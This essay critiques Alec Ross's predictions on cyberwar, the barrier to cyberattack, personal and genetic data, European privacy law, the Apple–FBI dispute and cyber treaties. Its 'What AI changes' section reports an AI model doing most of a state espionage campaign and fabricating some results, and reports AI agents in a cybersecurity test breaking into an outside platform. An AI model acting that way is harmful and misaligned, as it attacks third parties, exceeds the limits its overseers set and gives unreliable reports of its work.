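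Ross's forecast of a $175 billion cybersecurity market in 2017 was also too high. Gartner (2018), a research firm, put worldwide spending that year at $101.5 billion, using a definition it had just widened. Under the earlier, narrower definition, Gartner (2017) expected spending to grow 8 percent to $96.3 billion in 2018, which implies about $89 billion in 2017, or roughly half of what Ross predicted.

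Ross was right about the direction in both cases, and neither miss refutes his thesis, because one badly protected device in a power station matters more than a million connected light bulbs. But he told his Washington audience that the security threat "goes up exponentially" along with the production of data, and forecasters who assume exponential growth often expect changes too soon.

### The case against cyberwar

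The political scientist Thomas Rid rejects the idea of cyberwar in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that he later expanded into a book. He uses the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's definition, under which an act of war must be violent, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. Rid argues that no cyberattack has ever met all three conditions. He considers cyberattacks modern forms of sabotage, espionage and subversion, which are much older than computers. Lewis (2018) similarly reserves the word "attack" for violence or coercion with a political aim and treats espionage and crime separately.

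Ross and Rid disagree partly about words. Ross includes crime in the weaponization of code, so he could accept Rid's labels and still say that the harm is new in scale. But his thesis is about warfare, and much of its force comes from the comparison with nuclear weapons. By Rid's standard, neither the theft of Google's algorithms nor the attack on Aramco, which killed nobody, belongs in that comparison.

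In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argues that cyberattacks are bad at forcing an opponent to give in because the damage is usually temporary. Threats of cyberattack also work poorly. A government can display a missile and still use it later, but if it reveals exactly how it would attack a network, the victim can repair the weakness. Gartzke concludes that cyberattacks help most when they accompany ordinary military force, which favours states that are already strong.

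The war in Ukraine mostly supports Gartzke's argument. Russia released an unprecedented number of data-erasing programs around its 2022 invasion, but Ukraine kept fighting. Smeets told Hear This Idea that Russian hackers later concentrated more on helping conventional forces, for example by gaining access to security cameras. Ross's own story about officials who considered disabling Libya's air defences before an air campaign also fits Gartzke's argument.

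The most damaging objection is that the barrier to entry is high. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argues that serious sabotage requires so much intelligence, engineering and planning that it favours strong states over weak ones. According to Smeets, the Americans and Israelis mapped the plant at Natanz and rebuilt part of it for testing, using centrifuges that had belonged to Libya. They needed nuclear specialists as well as programmers.

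Smeets thinks some operations are easy, and he explains the difference by comparing two thieves. One walks down a dark street, sees a handbag in a parked car and smashes the window. The other must take a handbag from one particular moving car at two in the afternoon. Someone who has taken one hacking course can manage the digital equivalent of the first theft. The equivalent of the second needs skilled people, testing facilities and an organisation to direct them, and even experienced teams fail. Ukrainian defenders stopped Sandworm's attempt to cut the country's power in April 2022, though Mandiant, a security company, later reported that the group did cause a blackout that October.

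Ross's claim about the low barrier therefore holds for crude attacks but not for precise ones. He partly concedes this in the same talk where he stressed how little malware requires, saying that attacking the grid can't be easy because enough groups want to harm the United States that one of them would have done it. This is limited reassurance, since NotPetya showed that an imprecise attack can still cost billions.

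### What AI changes

If the main obstacle is the need for skilled people, AI that can do their work should lower it. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's Claude model to target about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people made a few important decisions. The model also made up some results, so the attackers had to check them.

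This shows that a state can now run such a campaign with far fewer people. Anthropic warned that less experienced groups might soon do the same, but this case isn't evidence that an amateur could. The attackers also depended on a service whose owner noticed them and closed their accounts. Attackers who can download a capable model and run it on their own machines would avoid that safeguard.

METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before.

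On 5 December 2026 the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They informed the American government first and have not named the algorithms or revealed their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed, after a briefing from the Americans, that the discovery is new and valid.

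This looks like a high barrier to entry. Two companies with enormous computing resources have knowledge that most governments lack, and they decide who to share it with. For now, very few organizations seem to have AI's most powerful capabilities for cyber conflict, but judging by the espionage campaign, ordinary attacks seem to be getting easier for anyone with access to a good model.

The concentration may not last. Two laboratories made the discovery independently, so a third could too, and rivals can now learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Building the best models now resembles Ross's description of building a bomb, which takes billions of dollars, rare scientists and scarce materials. But a thief could copy a finished model, unlike a stock of plutonium.

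## Rules for personal data and for cyberattacks

Ross expects people to lose much of their privacy and doubts that governments can prevent it. He was more hopeful about rules for cyberattacks in 2016, but by 2019 he had lost most of that hope.

### A record that begins in childhood

In passages collected in *Industries of the Future by Alec Ross Book Notes & Quotes*, Ross writes that a child who gets a phone or plays a first video game starts "a stack of personal data" that grows for life and that companies can sort, combine and sell. At the Carnegie Council, he said that he sent no email until after college and left no data behind when he played in the woods as a child, while his own children leave "digital fingerprints" from nearly the moment they wake up.

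If anything, Ross puts the start of a person's data record too late. Barassi points out in *Tech Companies Are Profiling Us From Before Birth* that tens of millions of prospective parents use fertility apps, so the record can begin before conception. Ross says people often trade their data for free or convenient services, but here the child bears the consequences of a trade the parents made.

Ross worries much less about surveillance by the American government than about what he calls sousveillance, meaning people recording one another with phones and leaving data trails. (Steve Mann, the engineer who coined the word, meant ordinary people turning cameras on those in authority.) In an interview with HuffPost, Ross gave the example of Good2Go, an app that let students record their consent to sex. Students would have created the record themselves, for a good reason, but the app's terms allowed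 the company to sell the data, and a hacker could steal it.

Ross bases his trust in the government on the countless hours he said he had spent in the White House Situation Room. He said officials there were trying to find terrorists and others planning harm, not to learn who was sleeping with whom, which the law forbade. But someone who receives finished intelligence reports wouldn't see misuse lower down. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator about twelve cases in ten years of staff deliberately misusing surveillance, several of them to look up partners or former partners. That number is small, but it includes only detected cases.

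A bigger problem is that governments can buy personal data. The security expert Schneier (2025) drew attention to a report that a data broker owned by major American airlines had sold border authorities access to passengers' domestic flight records. Ross's distinction is about who collects the data, which matters less once a government can buy it.

### Genetic data and 23andMe

Ross writes that the danger of genomic information becoming widely available is "difficult to overstate." People can change a stolen password but not their genes, which also reveal things about relatives who never took a test. According to the blog Speed of Creativity, his book highlights 23andMe, a Californian company that analyses customers' saliva for ancestry and health risks.

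In 2023 hackers entered about 14,000 23andMe accounts with passwords stolen from other websites. Because the service matches customers with their genetic relatives, the hackers could then collect information on 6.9 million people. Even careful customers could lose their privacy because a distant cousin had reused a password. The hackers advertised lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry. For most victims they got names, ancestry and family connections rather than the genetic code, so this was not the worst case Ross had in mind.

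23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, with the genetic data of about 15 million customers among its most valuable assets. More than two dozen states went to court to stop it from selling the data without customers' consent, and about 1.9 million people asked it to delete theirs. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder won with $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policy.

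Ross's alarm looks justified, since a company's failure put its customers' genetic data up for sale. Federal health-privacy law generally doesn't cover firms that sell tests directly to the public, so customers relied heavily on state officials, the bankruptcy court and the buyer's promises to protect their privacy. But many of them could still delete their data, which gave them more control than Ross suggests when he describes a permanent record.

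### His two doubts about European law

Ross had two doubts about Europe's strict privacy rules. The technologies don't collect or organise data by country, so a national law is poorly suited to regulating them. And a country that stops its companies from building products that intrude on privacy makes them less competitive in one of the world's fastest-growing industries.

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, two months after Ross's book came out, and has applied it since May 2018. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. People can see what data a company holds about them and often have it deleted. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

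The GDPR covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Silicon Continent explains that many firms also find it easier to follow European rules everywhere than to run separate systems, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But regulators have struggled to collect fines from Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that copied billions of photos from the internet and has no office in the EU. Ross's first doubt therefore applies mainly to foreign companies that have nothing to lose in Europe.

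His second doubt has more support. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), a paper critical of European regulation, reports that web traffic and data use in Europe fell by at least 10 percent. Janssen and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Demirer and colleagues found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) that, two years after the law took effect, European firms were storing 26 percent less data than comparable American firms.

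These numbers include effects that aren't harms. Storing less data is one of the law's aims, and some of the lost traffic is visits that websites could no longer record because the visitor refused. Europe's technology industry also trailed America's long before 2018. The studies leave out benefits, too. *Digitaler Omnibus* (netzpolitik.org, 2026) notes, for example, that Uber drivers used their right to see their data to defend their rights as workers.

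European governments now share Ross's second worry. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which it expected to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the package to concern about Europe's competitiveness. Under the proposal, information would no longer count as personal for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person behind it, and AI developers could more easily use personal data without asking for consent.

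On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their position. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected the new definition of personal data but supported easier AI training with added safeguards. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its position, so the GDPR's existing rules still apply.

### Whether people will become more forgiving

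Ross predicts that over the 15 years from 2016, scandals will stop shocking people because everyone's mistakes will survive in "indelible data." It mattered in 1992 whether Bill Clinton had inhaled marijuana, but Barack Obama's admission that he had used drugs barely affected his 2008 campaign. Ross also recalls that homosexuality was scandalous when he was in college, but is now widely accepted on campuses.

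In these examples people changed their minds about the behaviour, and it isn't clear that exposure was the reason. Gay people who came out helped change attitudes, but they chose to come out, which is very different from having a phone company or a hacker expose them. Ross also undercuts his forecast when he says that John F. Kennedy couldn't have the same sex life today because people would find out, since being found out would stop a president only if voters still minded.

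Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, predicted instead that continued leaks would lead people to keep their thoughts to themselves or share unpopular views only in person, according to a 2017 article in Harvard Magazine. People could become more tolerant of old photographs and, at the same time, more careful about what they write.

Forgiveness also doesn't help someone who did nothing wrong. When a questioner at the Carnegie Council asked about false claims that stay online forever, Ross answered that libel law should apply online too. She objected that an ordinary person can't hire a $100,000 law firm, and he replied that such people have to live with the consequences of free speech. AI has since made it easy to fabricate embarrassing images, and governments have passed laws against this rather than expecting people to get used to it. In 2025 the United States made it a federal crime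 to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones. Rijo notes that an EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs applies from 2 December 2026.

### Inevitable loss or a few years to choose

Ross told the Carnegie Council that we shouldn't simply accept the erosion of privacy but that it was "near inevitable". In the book he doubts whether society could return to a stronger notion of privacy even if it wanted to. Yet he ends the same chapter by saying we have "just a few years" to choose norms for managing data before they become nearly impossible to reverse.

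These claims are compatible if he means that companies will inevitably collect the data but society can still decide who may use it and for what. He told HuffPost that genomics and big data need oversight bodies like those that govern the internet, which bring together academics, businesses and governments. But he never clearly separates collection from use, and a reader who believed the "inevitable" passages would have little reason to join such a body.

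Ross was right that the choices about personal data rules mattered, but his prediction that they would soon be nearly irreversible has so far been wrong. More than ten years later, the rules are still changing. The EU began enforcing the GDPR after the book came out and is now considering loosening it, and about twenty American states have passed broad privacy laws since 2018.

### Apple and the FBI

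Ross argued firmly for protecting data in one dispute. After a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock an iPhone that one of the killers had used. Apple refused to write the software this required, which would have let investigators guess the passcode without limit.

Ross said he sides with law enforcement 80 or 90 percent of the time, but he opposed the FBI's demand that Apple build a back door because it would make Americans less safe. He said Chinese and Russian spies would use the back door too, and the other 195 governments could demand the same from Apple. China, he said, would use the access to investigate dissidents as well as terrorists.

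The order covered a single phone, so Ross overstated it by calling it a mandatory back door. His worry makes more sense as one about the precedent it could set. No court settled the question of precedent, because the FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case in March 2016.

Later events support his first reason. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that the Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone networks had reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps, which are back doors built for the police. The evidence for his second reason is less clear. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption there. So other governments do make such demands, but Britain didn't need an American precedent to make one.

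### Why he wanted treaties

Ross had the same concern about other countries' actions when he discussed cyberattacks. In April 2016, he said in remarks reported by FedTech that it was time for "a serious period of treaty-making in the cyber domain." He argued that the United States could lose the most in a cyberconflict because its intellectual property and infrastructure were more exposed than other countries'. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) cites an official estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $56 billion and $109 billion in 2016. These losses are large, but they don't show that other countries had less to lose.

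Ross said the United States had resisted an agreement because it had the best cyberweapons and any agreement would reduce its advantage. He compared this with the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and called the resistance a mistake because the barrier to entry is much lower for code.

HCSS's *Cyberstability Paper Series* (2021) recounts that Russia proposed a UN treaty against electronic and information weapons in 1998 and that the United States rejected it as unverifiable. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is harder to classify a program as a weapon, because the same program can test a network's defences or break into it, depending on who runs it. Ross doesn't say how a treaty would deal with this problem.

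Ross named two obstacles to a global treaty. Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance had damaged American credibility, and Russia, without which a treaty would mean little, was moving further from the United States. He was more hopeful about China, and told HuffPost that it would have more reason to protect intellectual property as it invested in its own research.

### When he would use a cyberweapon

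Ross didn't want to ban cyberweapons. He would use one if it saved a significant number of lives and the malware could be contained. He said that in Libya he would have used one to disable Tripoli's air defences if that had been possible.

The conditions are sensible but hard to apply, because officials have to predict both how many lives an attack will save and how far the malware will spread. Stuxnet reached tens of thousands of computers outside Natanz, though it did little damage to them. Its defenders could say that it delayed an Iranian bomb or an Israeli air strike, but nobody can count how many lives the delay saved. NotPetya clearly fails both conditions.

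Ross also wanted the government to define its duty to protect citizens from cyberattacks. He said that it defends everyone in a conventional war but has no duty to protect every company or person in a cyberattack. Large companies can pay for their own defence, but small firms and individuals mostly can't. He expected "more public-sector reach into our individual cybersecurity" but didn't say what form it should take. His position on Apple suggests that he would not want the state to have access to people's phones.

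Governments have since put more of the duty on manufacturers. The American cybersecurity strategy of 2023 called for moving the burden from individuals and small businesses to the companies best able to carry it. An EU law passed in 2024 will require makers of connected products to build in security and supply updates. Most of its obligations start in December 2027. This approach largely avoids the conflict with privacy, since making a product secure doesn't require officials to monitor its owner.

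### How his hopes faded

By September 2019, Ross saw "little to no prospect" of short-term progress on treaties or norms. The United States wouldn't accept European limits on intelligence gathering, China wouldn't admit to industrial espionage, Russia had gone on the attack, and criminals and other non-state groups would never follow agreements between governments.

The last reason is weak, because governments can agree to arrest hackers even though hackers don't sign treaties. They had already done so in the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. The convention legally requires its members, now about eighty states including the United States, to make it a crime to break into computers or damage data, and to help one another investigate. Russia and China have not joined.

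Ross told the Carnegie Council that cyberspace was "a law-free zone" and "a treaty-free zone." That is wrong, because he counts crime as part of the weaponization of code, and the Budapest Convention is a treaty on cybercrime. His claim is stronger for what governments do to one another, which the convention hardly restricts.

States had agreed on more limits to cyberattacks than Ross acknowledged. Nye's *The End of Cyber Anarchy* (2021) describes eleven voluntary norms that the UN General Assembly endorsed in December 2015, including that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers use their territory. Russia helped write the norms but attacked Ukraine's power grid in the same month they were endorsed.

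In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Obama pledged, without signing a treaty, that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye recorded a steep fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall began in 2014, before the pledge. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. Ross was therefore wrong to claim in 2019 that China would never agree to anything about industrial espionage, but he had good reason to doubt that it would comply.

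Whether such norms count as "widely held" depends on how often states can break a norm they endorse before it stops being one. Nye, a political scientist, thinks a norm can withstand many violations. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2022), he compares cyberattacks to ordinary crime, which laws and policing limit but do not end. States also took more than two decades after Hiroshima to begin reaching agreements on nuclear weapons. Kello (2021), by contrast, argues that existing law and norms are inadequate to prevent cyber conflict and that this helps explain why Western governments repeatedly fail to punish attackers. On balance, states did have shared rules, contrary to Ross's claim, but he was right that the rules did little to restrain the most powerful states.

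### Agreements since 2019

Three months after Ross dismissed the short-term prospects, the UN voted to start drafting a cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and more than sixty states, not including the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect only after forty have done so.

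Ross's argument about Apple also applies here. Members would have to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, even one committed without a computer. Human rights groups fear that repressive governments would use this against dissidents. A state may refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, so dissidents' protection depends heavily on how carefully officials check requests.

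Progress on attacks by states has been slower. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed in 2021 to set up a working group on the problem, according to the Center for the National Interest's *Can the US and Russia Agree on Cyber Rules?* (2021). The talks collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine. In July 2025 UN members agreed to replace a series of temporary groups with a permanent one, the Global Mechanism. It will discuss the eleven norms and possible new ones, but its decisions won't be binding, and any large power can block them because it works by consensus.

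In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios reported in September 2026 that Washington had announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help either government find out whether an incident was deliberate before retaliating, but it doesn't prohibit either from doing anything. The United States and Russia set up a similar link for cyber incidents in 2013. Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, after Russian hackers had already stolen and leaked the Democrats' emails.
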